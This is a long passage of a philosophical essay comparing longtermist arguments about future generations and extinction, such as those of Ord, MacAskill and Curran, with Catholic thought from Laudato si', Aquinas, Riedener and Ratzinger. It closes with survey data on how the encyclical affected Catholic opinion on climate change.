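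In *Existential risk*, a chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also gives reasons to protect humanity's future that don't depend on adding up future lives. They concern our past, the character of our civilisation and our possible place in the universe. Earlier people passed on their knowledge to us and began projects that no single generation can finish, such as ending war and understanding nature. If we let humanity die out, we would betray them and destroy every language and tradition they left. Burke's partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn expresses a similar thought. Ord also attributes virtues and vices to humanity as a whole, so humanity shows a lack of prudence if it gambles with its entire future. And if there is no other intelligent life, we may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it or act for moral reasons.

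The appeal to the past resembles Paul VI's remark about heirs and has the same weakness: people who inherited little would owe little. The appeal to character is close to paragraph 160 of *Laudato si'*, where Francis says our own dignity is at stake. None of these reasons gets stronger as the number of future people increases, so they can make the long-term future one of our main priorities but can't show that it outweighs everything else.

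According to a review of *The Precipice* in *The New York Review of Books*, Ord once took comfort in the thought that the end of humanity might not be bad, since people who never exist cannot suffer. The reviewer finds Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete.

### From the best outcome to a duty

To show that their argument creates a duty, Greaves and MacAskill need to link what would be best to what we ought to do. They propose that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, we would have to sacrifice fairly little, and doing so would violate no serious moral constraint. They do not think a better future would justify atrocities.

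The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the link because she thinks our duty to help others is limited and leaves us some choice about whom to help. A blog post, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, answers her with a story about a drowning man. Your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save him, but you don't press it because you have devoted yourself to music and saving him would not advance that cause. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse. But pressing the button would save a particular man, whereas the actions longtermists argue for would usually improve each future person's prospects only very slightly.

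The philosopher Emma Curran builds her objection on that difference. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a donor, Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. His money would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves

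100 million × 0.0000005 = 50 lives,

which is forty more than the treatment. Each patient, however, can say that she will die without Arthur's help. Each citizen can say only that her chance of survival will be lower by one in two million. If we compare complaints one pair at a time, the patients win, and they would still win if the country had a trillion people.

Limited aggregation lets us add up claims that are close enough in size to the strongest one, but Curran argues that the citizens' claims are much too small. Her test is whether a person could decently insist on such a claim on their own behalf. If a man sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road and no one else is near, it would be wrong for him to let her choke to avoid a tiny risk of being killed as he crosses. On Curran's view, this shows that a tiny risk of death does not compete with a nearly certain one.

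Counting the people who will actually die doesn't help Arthur justify the research, because the catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or no one. If the risk struck each citizen separately, about a hundred would die without the research and about fifty with it, so he could tell the patients that choosing them would mean fifty more deaths. But with this catastrophe, he can be almost certain that nobody will die because he chose the patients. Curran therefore reduces each citizen's complaint about death to one two-millionth of its full strength, and the patients' complaints are again stronger. She thinks most people in the far future are in the citizens' position, because we have so little reliable control over what happens to them.

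In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran raises an uncomfortable consequence of her own reasoning. She describes a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million. A government can either remove the danger or pay for a treatment that will save one man, Donald. Removing the danger saves 5,000 people in expectation, and most of us would want the government to do it, but her argument seems to favour saving Donald.

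She replies that governments should judge their disaster programmes as a whole. A single project like this has a one in 2,000 chance of saving anybody, but a programme of 10,000 such projects in different places would have a more than 99% chance of saving at least one city. She doubts that anyone could run enough projects against far-future catastrophes to get a similar result. She admits that her reply is flawed because it could justify a useless project that was added to a successful programme.

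Greaves and MacAskill have a similar objection to views that limit aggregation. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, can expect to do very little for any other particular person, yet may still have a duty to act. They note that neither the Briton nor the citizen gives up a chance to save many identified people, whereas Arthur would, so the volcano case is harder for Curran than their cases are. Curran accepts that some readers will take such cases as evidence against her assumptions about aggregation. She suspects that no theory can both forbid sacrificing one life to spare many people a minor inconvenience and allow us to attend to catastrophic risks.

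Her objection is strongest against a private donor whose gift changes a risk by a few parts in a billion. It is much weaker when a government can cut a risk from 10% to 5%, because each person's complaint is substantial. Her objection also concerns people who could reduce a danger, whereas Francis's rule about irreversible damage in paragraph 186 applies to people whose projects would create one. A Catholic can therefore agree with Curran about Arthur and still demand proof of safety from anyone building a dangerous system.

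### Surviving and flourishing

Longtermists have mostly tried to prevent catastrophes. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, now also wants them to improve the futures in which humanity survives. He thinks that survival alone would probably give us only a small fraction of what the future could be worth. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express this as a product:

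expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing.

"Surviving" is the probability that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century, and "Flourishing" is how good we can expect the future to be if we do. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best possible future, their product is 8%. Making survival certain would raise the product only to 10%, whereas doubling Flourishing to 20% would raise it to 16%.

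The example does not show that doubling Flourishing is feasible. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) judges that flourishing is a larger and more neglected problem than survival but probably harder to make progress on, and concludes that the two deserve roughly similar priority. It is easier to say what would count as preventing extinction than which institutions or values would lead to an excellent future, and people who are confident they know might try to impose their answer on everyone else.

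With this change, longtermists come closer to Francis, who asks in paragraph 160 about the direction and meaning of the world we leave behind as well as its condition. But longtermists and Francis measure success differently. By MacAskill's measure, a future in which everyone had everything on the Second Vatican Council's list, from food to the freedom to found a family, might still be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

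## People who may never exist, and the end of humanity

The same ten generations lived under both plan A and plan B, and only their welfare differed. Real choices on that scale also change who is born, and the worst of them could mean that nobody is. This is a difficulty for the view that we owe something to later people, because owing something normally requires someone to whom it is owed.

### Why ruining the planet might harm nobody

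Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large policy influences which jobs people take, whom they marry and when they have children, and after a century or two these changes will have affected everybody's ancestry. In a late paper, Parfit observes that we usually cannot tell whether our acts will lead to more people or fewer, but can much more easily predict that they will lead to different people.

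He had already built a puzzle on this fact in *Reasons and Persons*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it. A community must either deplete certain resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under conservation. It will then be much lower for a long time, although people's lives will still be worth living. As an illustration, suppose each generation contains a billion people. Under conservation, everyone has a quality of life of 50. Under depletion, it is 55 for the first eight generations and 20 for the next forty.

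A woman born three hundred years after the community chose depletion would not have existed under conservation, because some of her ancestors would never have met. Somebody else would now be living at 50. So we can't show that depletion harmed her by comparing her life with the one she would have had under conservation. Her life is hard but worth living, so she is no worse off than if the community had conserved its resources. The same is true of everyone else in the forty poor generations, and the people of the first two centuries were slightly better off under depletion, so the choice seems to have been worse for nobody.

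This is the non-identity problem. It depends on the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the first of three intuitions that conflict here. If we keep that intuition, we have to say that depletion was not wrong, which hardly anyone can believe.

Some harms to the distant future do not raise the problem. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. One missed inspection plausibly makes no difference to who is born, so those people would have lived safely if he had done his job, and he has harmed them in the ordinary sense. But if a whole country runs its economy on cheap power and buries the waste, a woman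 whom the waste poisons in 2526 would probably never have been born without that policy.

The total view avoids the problem because it does not ask who exists:

Depletion: (8 × 1 billion × 55) + (40 × 1 billion × 20) = 1,240 billion

Conservation: 48 × 1 billion × 50 = 2,400 billion

On the total view, conservation is better by 1,160 billion, whoever the people are. This is an advantage of the view, but anyone who looks only at the total and ignores who exists must also accept the repugnant conclusion, which is the view's worst problem.

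We don't have to go that far to condemn depletion. Parfit also defends a more modest claim, which requires no judgment about larger populations. If the same number of people would live either way, it is better if the people who live are the ones whose lives would be more worth living. He thinks this is true even though never existing would not have been worse for them. The claim doesn't apply when the numbers differ, including when one outcome has no future people.

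People who judge acts by individual complaints find it harder to explain why depletion is wrong. The woman at 20 has no complaint against depletion if a complaint means that she would otherwise have been better off. Everyone alive when the community decides can complain about conservation, because they would each lose 5 points under it. Comparing complaints one pair at a time therefore favors depletion. A contractualist can respond by letting people complain that their lives fall below a decent minimum, whatever the alternative was. This gives people at 20 a complaint. But if the poor generations lived at a tolerable 45, they would have no complaint, and depletion would still seem wrong.

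### Owing something to whoever comes next

Francis's argument depends on whether the woman received what was hers, not on how her life compares with another she might have had.

Suppose a benefactor leaves £50,000 for whoever is teaching at the village school in 2060, and the trustee steals it. The best candidates hear that the school is broke and apply elsewhere, so a young woman gets a job that she would otherwise never have been offered. The theft has made her better off, but she is still entitled to demand the money, because her claim comes with the post, however she got it.

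On the inheritance view, later people have a claim on the earth because they are the human beings who will live here after us, whoever they turn out to be. We wrong them if the planet they receive is worse than the one they were due. We can therefore wrong people without making them worse off than they would have been, so the intuition behind the non-identity problem, that wronging people requires making them worse off, is false.

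Somebody could still repay the teacher, but nobody could ever have given the woman at 20 a conserved planet, because she would not have been born if the community had conserved its resources. People can, however, have rights that nobody could have satisfied. If a landlord lets one flat to two tenants, he cannot satisfy both, and the tenant left without a home has still been cheated. The landlord should have avoided creating a claim that he couldn't meet. The community could have avoided doing so by conserving its resources, since the people born afterwards would have received what they were due.

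So the inheritance view answers the non-identity problem if later people have a share in the earth. The teacher's case cannot show that they do, because in that case a benefactor had clearly left the money to someone.

The answer is also incomplete. Suppose a generation received a world at 50 and could, without giving anything up, leave either a world at 50 or a world at 60, with different people born in each. If it owed its successors only what it had received, nobody could complain if it left 50. Yet leaving 60 would surely be better, as both the total view and Parfit's modest claim imply.

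Agius warns in a single phrase against ignoring the dignity of future generations under the "excuse" of their non-identity. He does not say why it is only an excuse, but his picture of all generations as one community suggests an argument. An orchestra can be superb in 1950 and dreadful in 2000 without any player having got worse, because its members have changed. In the same way, depletion could be bad for humankind without being bad for any particular human being. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also proposes a solution that Parfit had not considered, based on a commitment to the future of humanity as a shared project.

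A community's decline, like an orchestra's, matters mainly because of its effect on people, which makes it hard to say that we owe the duty to the community itself. If humankind can have a grievance when no human being has one, it begins to look like something for which people might be sacrificed. It is safer to say that later people hold the claim as members of the community. The idea of a community still adds something, because a community can end as well as become poorer.

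### If nobody comes next

If the claim to the inheritance belongs to whoever comes next, nobody holds it when no one comes next. A generation that leaves forty billion people at 20 wrongs all of them, but if it ruins the earth and then has no children, it wrongs none of them, since they never exist. If handing on the inheritance were our only duty to the future, a generation could, perversely, escape it by making sure it had no heirs.

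Parfit's best-known comparison, which the profile *Derek Parfit* summarises, illustrates the difficulty. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that peace is best and the second war is worst. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater.

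With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion. The second also kills the other 80 million. If only deaths count, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. If the 80 million survivors would have rebuilt civilisation and had 100 trillion descendants, the second step results in the loss of more than twelve thousand times as many lives as the first. The political theorist Matthew Rendall cites an estimate that a war that killed everyone would be about a million times worse. He contrasts this with Richard Posner's 2004 estimate that extinction would cost $600 trillion, which Posner offered as a very conservative figure. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive.

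One can feel that the end of humanity would be distinctively bad without relying on such numbers. Mogensen remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views about whether this difference matters into three groups. On "equivalence" views, extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering that bring it about. On "further-loss" views, something else is lost as well. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if there were no more people.

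Longtermists clearly hold a further-loss view, but Francis's position is less clear. In the four paragraphs on justice between generations, he describes what we owe to "those who will follow us", but he does not state that we have a duty to ensure that anyone does. He does recognise the danger that humanity could destroy itself. In paragraph 4 he quotes Paul VI's warning that humanity could destroy nature and become a victim of that destruction, and in paragraph 163 he hopes that dialogue will help us escape a "spiral of self-destruction". But the duty in paragraph 160 is to leave future generations "an inhabitable planet", and the planet could still be inhabitable if everyone died painlessly tomorrow.

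On its own, the inheritance argument supports an equivalence view. A believer can add that humanity would wrong God by wiping itself out, just as a trustee would betray the person who set up the trust by making sure that no heir was ever born. That is a good reply if God wants more heirs, but Catholics have to look outside the four paragraphs to show that he does.

Agius writes that shortsighted policies may rob future generations of their "legitimate right of existence". Taken literally, this would give people who may never exist a right to be born. Every couple who stopped at two children would then violate the rights of the other children they could have had, which Agius cannot intend. He presumably means that people who are born have a right to the resources they need to stay alive.

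### A duty of the multitude

Aquinas comes closer to what is missing. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether virginity is unlawful?*, he considers an objection to the celibacy of monks and nuns. God commands people in Genesis to increase and multiply, so someone who refuses all sex would seem to sin against the good of the species, just as someone who refused all food would sin against his own good.

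Aquinas replies that some duties fall on each person and others on the group as a whole. Each person has to eat, because nobody else can do it for him. Procreation is a duty of "the whole multitude", which is fulfilled if enough people have children, while others devote themselves to contemplation. He compares this to an army in which some stand guard, some carry the standards and some fight. All these jobs are necessary, but no soldier has to do all of them. His *Summa contra Gentiles*, which Joseph Rickaby translated as *Of God and His Creatures*, likewise calls procreation a necessity of the species and not of the individual.

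This duty requires that there be future people, but it does not depend on their total number, so a billion people who replace themselves fulfil it as completely as ten billion. It also explains why the second of Parfit's two wars is worse than the first by more than the 80 million extra deaths, because only after the first can the multitude still do what God commanded.

It is harder to say who is at fault when the multitude fails. If every sentry deserts, an officer can order other soldiers to take their places, but no one has that role for humanity. Aquinas allows each person to abstain because others are making "sufficient provision". If everyone decided separately, for respectable reasons, not to have children, that permission would presumably lapse, but he does not say whose would lapse first.

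The command also rests on Aquinas's theory of natural law, in which we can see God's plan in the inclinations he has given us, such as the inclinations to stay alive, raise children and seek the truth. Without God, an inclination is just a fact about us, and we ought to resist many of our inclinations. Aquinas used the theory to condemn any sex that people know cannot lead to children. Many Christians now reject that conclusion, and they need some way to show that the duty to continue the species still holds.

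Christians have not always thought that the human race must go on. Augustine, whom Aquinas often quotes, was asked how the human race would continue if everybody gave up sex. He answered that he wished everybody would, from pure motives, because the City of God would fill much sooner and the world would end sooner. He was imagining a world of saints, not a nuclear war, but his answer shows that one can take Genesis seriously and still welcome a peaceful end to the human race.

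In another article of the *Summa*, *Of The Preservation Of The Species*, Aquinas argues that nature aims chiefly at the good of the species in plants and animals, because the individuals die and only the species can last. But human beings have immortal souls, he says, so God also aims at the "multitude of individuals" for its own sake. On this view, people are not mere carriers of the species. This also brings Aquinas a little nearer to the longtermists, since God apparently wants many people to exist and values each of them. But Aquinas never infers that more people are always better, and if God creates every soul, a Christian could reasonably leave the number to God.

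### Riedener's three arguments

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to extinction. Riedener considers only cases in which people cause their own extinction and no other intelligent beings take their place. He argues that such an extinction would be a moral disaster in three respects.

His first argument starts from Aquinas's precept. When one person ignores it, only that person fails, and the rest of humanity carries on. If we wiped ourselves out, we would all fail with no chance to try again, and we would also fail at everything else God made us for, since people have to be alive to be just or wise or to know God.

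The next argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest of sins. Proud people claim powers that belong to God, such as the power to decide who lives and who dies. Riedener thinks that if we destroyed ourselves, it would most likely be with a technology we wrongly believed we could control. In his view, our extinction would therefore show that we had overestimated ourselves, and it would amount to a decision about life and death for an enormous number of people. The argument fits reckless people well, but it fits less well if a careful generation takes every reasonable precaution and is unlucky. Riedener also counts preventing someone from coming into existence as a decision about life and death, which could make ordinary contraception a sin of the same kind. He offers only tentative ways to avoid this conclusion.

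Riedener's last argument is about the goodness of creation. Aquinas taught that human beings are the only bodily creatures who can know God and who are made in his image. Riedener says that for a standard utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world with a single lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas the two worlds differ in kind, because without us nothing in the physical universe would bear God's image.

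This argument is the most useful of the three for a Catholic, because losing humanity would diminish creation even if no particular person had a complaint. An obvious objection is that creation might be better off without us, as some pro-extinctionists believe. Francis writes in paragraph 69, which Agius quotes, that other living beings "have a value of their own in God's eyes", and people are driving many of them to extinction. Aquinas would answer that no number of other species can replace the one that bears God's image. In paragraph 83 Francis also gives human beings the task of leading all creatures back to their Creator, so the other creatures would lose something too if nobody were left to do it. Both answers require faith. They also leave open how long humanity must last, since Christians believe that the dead will rise, and so those who bear God's image will not be gone forever.

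Riedener argues that reducing the risk of extinction is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, rather than a kind of charity. We reduce the risk in order not to do something terrible. People may favour those close to them when they are being generous, but a killing is just as wrong if the victim dies in a thousand years as if he dies in a month. For the same reason, nobody can make up for endangering humanity by giving more to the poor. Because some acts are always wrong, we may not murder a scientist to make the world safer, though utilitarianism might require it.

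If the duty really is like the duty not to kill, it falls on those who would do the killing. A nurse who gives to famine relief and has nothing to do with nuclear weapons does not violate it. Riedener nevertheless says that Christians have strong reasons to give money to research on extinction risks, even if that leaves them with much less for traditional charity. He bases this on what humanity as a whole ought to do. Humanity as a whole does build nuclear weapons, but it doesn't follow that the nurse must pay to restrain them.

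Risk causes another problem, because nearly everything a modern society does might add some tiny chance of catastrophe, and a duty that we could never weigh against anything else would forbid it all. Riedener therefore turns to Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, which allows us to cause harm that we foresee but do not intend only if the good we aim at is in proportion to the harm and there is no safer way to achieve it. He compares our present conduct to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to avoid being late for a faculty meeting.

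The comparison is fair, since most of the safety measures he has in mind would cost little. But to decide what is proportionate, we have to say how bad extinction would be and how likely it is. Riedener accepts that a modern version of the doctrine would use expected value or something similar. If losing God's image from creation is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs everything else. If it is only finitely bad, we need at least a rough figure, which Aquinas does not give. The Thomist therefore still faces the longtermist's difficulty with tiny probabilities, although much later and in fewer cases.

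### What the living would lose

Paragraph 160 suggests a different approach, in which extinction could be a loss to us, who certainly exist. Francis says there that the state in which we leave the planet has to do with "the ultimate meaning of our earthly sojourn". That meaning is at least as much in doubt if nobody will inherit our work.

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has worked out a secular version of this idea. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to suppose that they will live out their normal lives, but that the earth will be destroyed soon after they die. In the best-known version, an asteroid hits it thirty days later. It is hard to imagine a cancer researcher working with the same conviction, and much else would seem less worth doing. Scheffler infers that in one respect the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own survival. We carry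 on knowing that we will die, but the prospect of everyone's disappearance would make it far harder to find anything worthwhile.

His later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* distinguishes four kinds of reason, which Greaves lists in a review. We have reasons of interest, because the value of many of our activities depends partly on what happens long after we die, and reasons of love, because we love humanity or parts of it. We also have reasons of valuation, because anyone who values music or a language wants it to last, and reasons of reciprocity, because we depend on our successors for the meaning of our work and they depend on us for nearly everything else. Scheffler offers these as an alternative to the utilitarian account, in which concern for the future is mainly a moral duty that we act on out of sympathy.

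Hiller argues that the inference from the asteroid is fallacious. It is also unclear how far ahead these reasons extend. Cancer researchers go to work even though it is well known that the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable. If an ending in a billion years doesn't undermine our projects, perhaps an ending in five hundred years wouldn't either.

A more serious weakness is that Scheffler's reasons depend on what people happen to care about. A generation that lived for pleasure and was indifferent to its successors would lose very little by being the last. Francis has an advantage here, because he would say that such people had lost sight of their own dignity, which does not depend on their tastes. But this claim needs an account of what human life is for, and his is religious. Someone who expects to rise from the dead may also find the asteroid less threatening to the meaning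 of his life than Scheffler's readers do.

The philosopher Toby Handfield accepts that attachments provide the main reasons to prolong the human species. But *Homo sapiens* will not exist forever, so some generation has to be last. The final few generations will still have reasons to go on because of their attachments and projects. Impartial reasons may favour survival now, but Handfield expects that they will eventually favour hastening the end. Our descendants might then have to choose between preserving what they love and doing what is impartially best.

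### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Contractualism gives no weight to the value of humanity, since only individuals can have complaints. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count on a contractualist approach. It is hard to see what objection a contractualist could have if everyone freely and cheerfully decided not to have children.

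Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people who might exist could have a claim to exist. If they are right, contractualists can condemn even a painless extinction. But there is no obvious way to grant this claim to the next generation while denying it to the countless other people we could create but never will.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable in itself, and that the fitting response to such a thing is to sustain it. People who love tigers, for example, want there to be tigers in a thousand years, but not as many as the planet can hold.

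This is very close to Riedener's argument from the goodness of creation, but it doesn't require a Creator. It explains why the second of Parfit's wars is much worse than the first, and it avoids the repugnant conclusion. It is probably the best option for a secular reader who refuses to add up the value of lives.

It has two costs. People attracted to it usually think that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. The economist and philosopher John Broome showed that this is harder to maintain than it sounds, and Frick discusses his objection. Consider three possible worlds:

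| World | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | never exists |
| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 |

If adding Bob is neutral, world 2 is not worse than world 1. World 3 is better than world 2, because Bob gains 30 and Ann loses only 5. So world 3 is not worse than world 1 either. But worlds 1 and 3 differ only in Bob's existence, which was supposed to be neutral, and Ann's loss, which is bad. Bob's existence has cancelled out her loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up bad things that ought to count.

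The other problem is that we have to know what "humanity" is before we can sustain it. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, doubts that most people use the word to mean simply all living human beings. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which is independent of its members at any given time. It is then unclear what would count as humanity's survival. A few thousand people in a bunker, with no books and no hope of leaving, would preserve the species but not much else we value. Riedener raises the opposite case, in which human beings turn into non-human AI. He cannot decide whether we would then have missed our purpose or fulfilled it.

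### Whether the end of history lowers the stakes

Christians believe that God will one day end history, and some conclude that he will not let humanity end it first. Paragraph 13 of *Laudato si'* may seem to support this conclusion, since Francis writes there that the Creator "does not abandon us". God's promise to Noah that no flood will ever again destroy all life may seem to support it too.

The promise covers only floods. Riedener points out that the Bible has more passages about a grim end than about a boundless future, and that in the Book of Revelation the nations gather for war just before earth and heaven vanish. God has evidently permitted much misery, so we can hardly be sure that he would prevent such an end. Christians also believe that providence governs the roads, but they still stop at red lights and check their brakes. The theologian Dominic Roser thinks that faith does justify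 giving up some control. Riedener finds this position unstable, because it would be odd for God to want believers to check their brakes half as often as atheists do. Francis himself immediately adds that humanity still has the ability to work together.

Belief in a final day affects the longtermist's calculation, just as a lasting risk of extinction would. If there is a 1% chance in every century that God will end history, we can expect about a trillion future lives instead of 100 trillion, and a given reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a hundredth as much. The belief makes no difference to the Thomist, whose duty does not depend on the number of future lives. A tenant whose landlord may return at any time has no more right to burn the house down than one with a long lease. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay for a Catholic publication, goes further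 and presents safeguarding humanity as a way of cooperating with God's purpose for history.

The belief that the dead go to God doesn't show that extinction is no tragedy. The same reasoning would imply that murdering a saint is no tragedy, which no Christian accepts.

Catholics therefore have good reasons to regard the end of humanity as worse than the deaths it would involve, but those reasons come from Aquinas and the doctrine of creation, not from the idea that the world belongs to our successors. They also have no way to measure how much worse it would be. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would cut the chance of a war that kills 99% of people by one percentage point, and the second would cut the chance of a war that kills everyone by a tenth of a point. The first prevents about 79 million deaths in expectation and the second 8 million. A longtermist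 who expects 100 trillion descendants will add another 100 billion lives to the second and choose it. A contractualist who agrees with Finneron-Burns will probably choose the first. A Catholic has to weigh preventing nearly ten times as many deaths against reducing the chance of losing something irreplaceable, and neither Francis nor Aquinas says how to compare them.

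## Whether solidarity moves people to act for the future

A government will not fund either of those programmes unless enough people want it to, and people often fail to do what they know they should. Why something is a duty is a separate question from why people do it. A divorced father owes child support because he is the child's father, and he still owes it if he stops loving the child. He may pay out of love, out of shame, or because a court takes the money from his wages.

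Someone could accept that later generations own a share of the earth, or that their welfare adds up to an enormous total, and still do nothing for them. How many people an idea moves doesn't determine whether it is true, and this applies both to longtermism's appeal to large numbers and to the idea that the earth is a shared inheritance. But anyone who wants later generations to receive a habitable world also needs a motive that people will act on.

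### Four motives that weaken with distance

Wygnanski (2024), in *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*, starts from the dangers that worry longtermists, including AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases. He cites a forecasting study that estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. He finds parts of longtermism overambitious, but thinks people can see the sense in avoiding a catastrophe without accepting all of it. The difficulty is that avoiding one requires sacrifices. Rich countries would have to burn less fuel, nuclear powers would have to disarm, and everybody might have to wait longer for the benefits of AI.

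The psychologist Charles Batson distinguishes four kinds of motive, and Wygnanski argues that each gets weaker over long stretches of time. Self-interest gives us little reason to act for future people, because they can do almost nothing for us. Altruism usually depends on sympathy, and it is hard to sympathise with people who may never exist. Loyalty to a group weakens as the group gets larger. The fourth motive is principle, the wish to live up to a moral ideal, but philosophers disagree about which ideal applies. Utilitarians have to weigh an almost infinite amount of possible good and bad, while contractualists struggle to imagine an agreement with the unborn. Kant was troubled that earlier generations labour on a building that only later ones will live in.

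The Catholic theologian Wygnanski discusses solidarity under group loyalty and concedes that the needs of family, community and nation overpower it. John Paul II hoped solidarity would become a settled virtue, but on Wygnanski's account it is weak toward future generations, to whom Francis wants to extend it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Wygnanski quotes, explains that love, friendship and solidarity normally depend on meeting people face to face, and we can think of future people only in the abstract.

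Wygnanski's point about principle also shows that the grounds of a duty and the motives for fulfilling it are partly connected, since people who doubt that they owe anything are less likely to act. But he probably understates how much large numbers can motivate people. By his own account, the size of the possible future has "captivated" utilitarians, and some of them have built a field of research around it. Large numbers evidently move some people, though perhaps not many.

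### Ratzinger's hope

Wygnanski looks for a better motive in the work of Joseph Ratzinger, the German theologian who later became Benedict XVI. Ratzinger distrusted the hope that people could build a perfect world for themselves. In a talk in Prague, he compared that world to the fruit that Tantalus can never reach in the Greek myth. That perfect world always belongs to some later generation, and people use up the present for its sake. Wygnanski applies this to the longtermist hope of a galaxy full of happy people, and says it will make very little difference to him if that never happens.

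Ratzinger distinguished hope for the future from hope for eternity. The future comes after the present and is cut off from it, but eternity is God's own life, which is not later than anything and so can enter the present. A Christian who hopes for the kingdom of God therefore hopes for something that has already begun, wherever people act justly or love one another. Ratzinger also taught that Christ joins everyone's relationship with God to his own, so a believer who turns towards God does not turn away from other people. Wygnanski argues that this union, which Christians call the Body of Christ, extends over all of history and so includes people who will live long after us.

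This seems to help because a believer's bond with future people runs through Christ, whom the believer takes to be present now, rather than directly to them. If loyalty weakens as a group grows, a direct bond ought to be weakest in a group that contains everyone who will ever live. But two strangers may look after each other because they love the same friend, however far apart they live, and someone born in ten thousand years is as close to Christ as someone born next year.

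Ratzinger asks how the dead could be at peace while others still suffer because of them. If he is right, people who buried poisonous waste remain bound to those it poisons five hundred years later. A believer would then have a strong and partly self-interested reason to bury it properly, even though self-interest was supposed to give people no reason to prevent harm so far in the future.

Wygnanski quotes Saint Paul's complaint that he does not do the good he wants to do, and hopes to help with this problem rather than prove that we have an obligation. He thinks solidarity may make Christians who already hear arguments for reducing these risks more likely to act on them, and less likely to forget future generations altogether when making decisions. He suspects that indifference is now a greater obstacle than uncertainty.

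The same faith can also make people less anxious about the future. Ratzinger wrote that nothing good "goes for nothing", and people consoled by this may see less need to act. A former Catholic made a related objection to *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, whose author, a priest, had posted it on a forum for effective altruists. The objection was that if Christ is to judge the living as well as the dead when he returns, humanity cannot destroy itself first. The priest calls this a presumption, and he may well be right, but ordinary believers' motivation to act depends on which conclusion they draw.

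Some Christians do take their beliefs about the end times as a reason not to act. In the 2014 survey that Miller cites, 77% of evangelical Protestants connected natural disasters with the end times, against about half of Americans overall. A 2008 survey by the Lutheran World Federation found Christians who saw climate change as a sign of an apocalypse that God wills and that people should not try to prevent. Ratzinger would have rejected that view. But Wygnanski's proposal is partly a prediction about how believers will behave, and he supports it with theology rather than data.

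### Opinion after the encyclical

The nearest thing to a test came in 2015, when researchers measured what Americans thought about climate change before and after Francis published *Laudato si'*. For *The Francis Effect* (2015), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, researchers surveyed the same people in the spring, before the encyclical came out in June, and again in early October, after Francis had visited the United States. Commonweal reports that there were 905 of them, including 222 Catholics. The answers of the Catholics changed as follows:

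| View of global warming among Catholics | Spring 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is happening | 31% | 44% |
| Consider it a major moral issue | 18% | 23% |
| Consider it a lifestyle issue | 35% | 44% |
| Believe that human activity causes it | 57% | 56% |

Certainty rose substantially. The share who saw a major moral issue rose by only five points, which is about eleven people in a sample of 222. Views on whether human beings are responsible, which Francis had stressed, showed no real change.

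When asked directly, 35% of the Catholics said that Francis had influenced their views, but most of these said "a little". According to Climate Access' *The Francis Effect*, half of the Americans who reported an influence had become more concerned about global warming, while 8% had become less concerned. Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015) reports that 18% of Catholics had heard at least a little discussion of the pope's views in church, while 56% had heard of them through the media. The survey had no comparison group that knew nothing of Francis, so other events of that year could explain some of the change.

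Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, reached a gloomier conclusion. Their interviewers telephoned 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical came out and another 1,374 in the two weeks after. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Catholics followed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change, seemingly because many of them lowered their opinion of him when he disagreed with their party.

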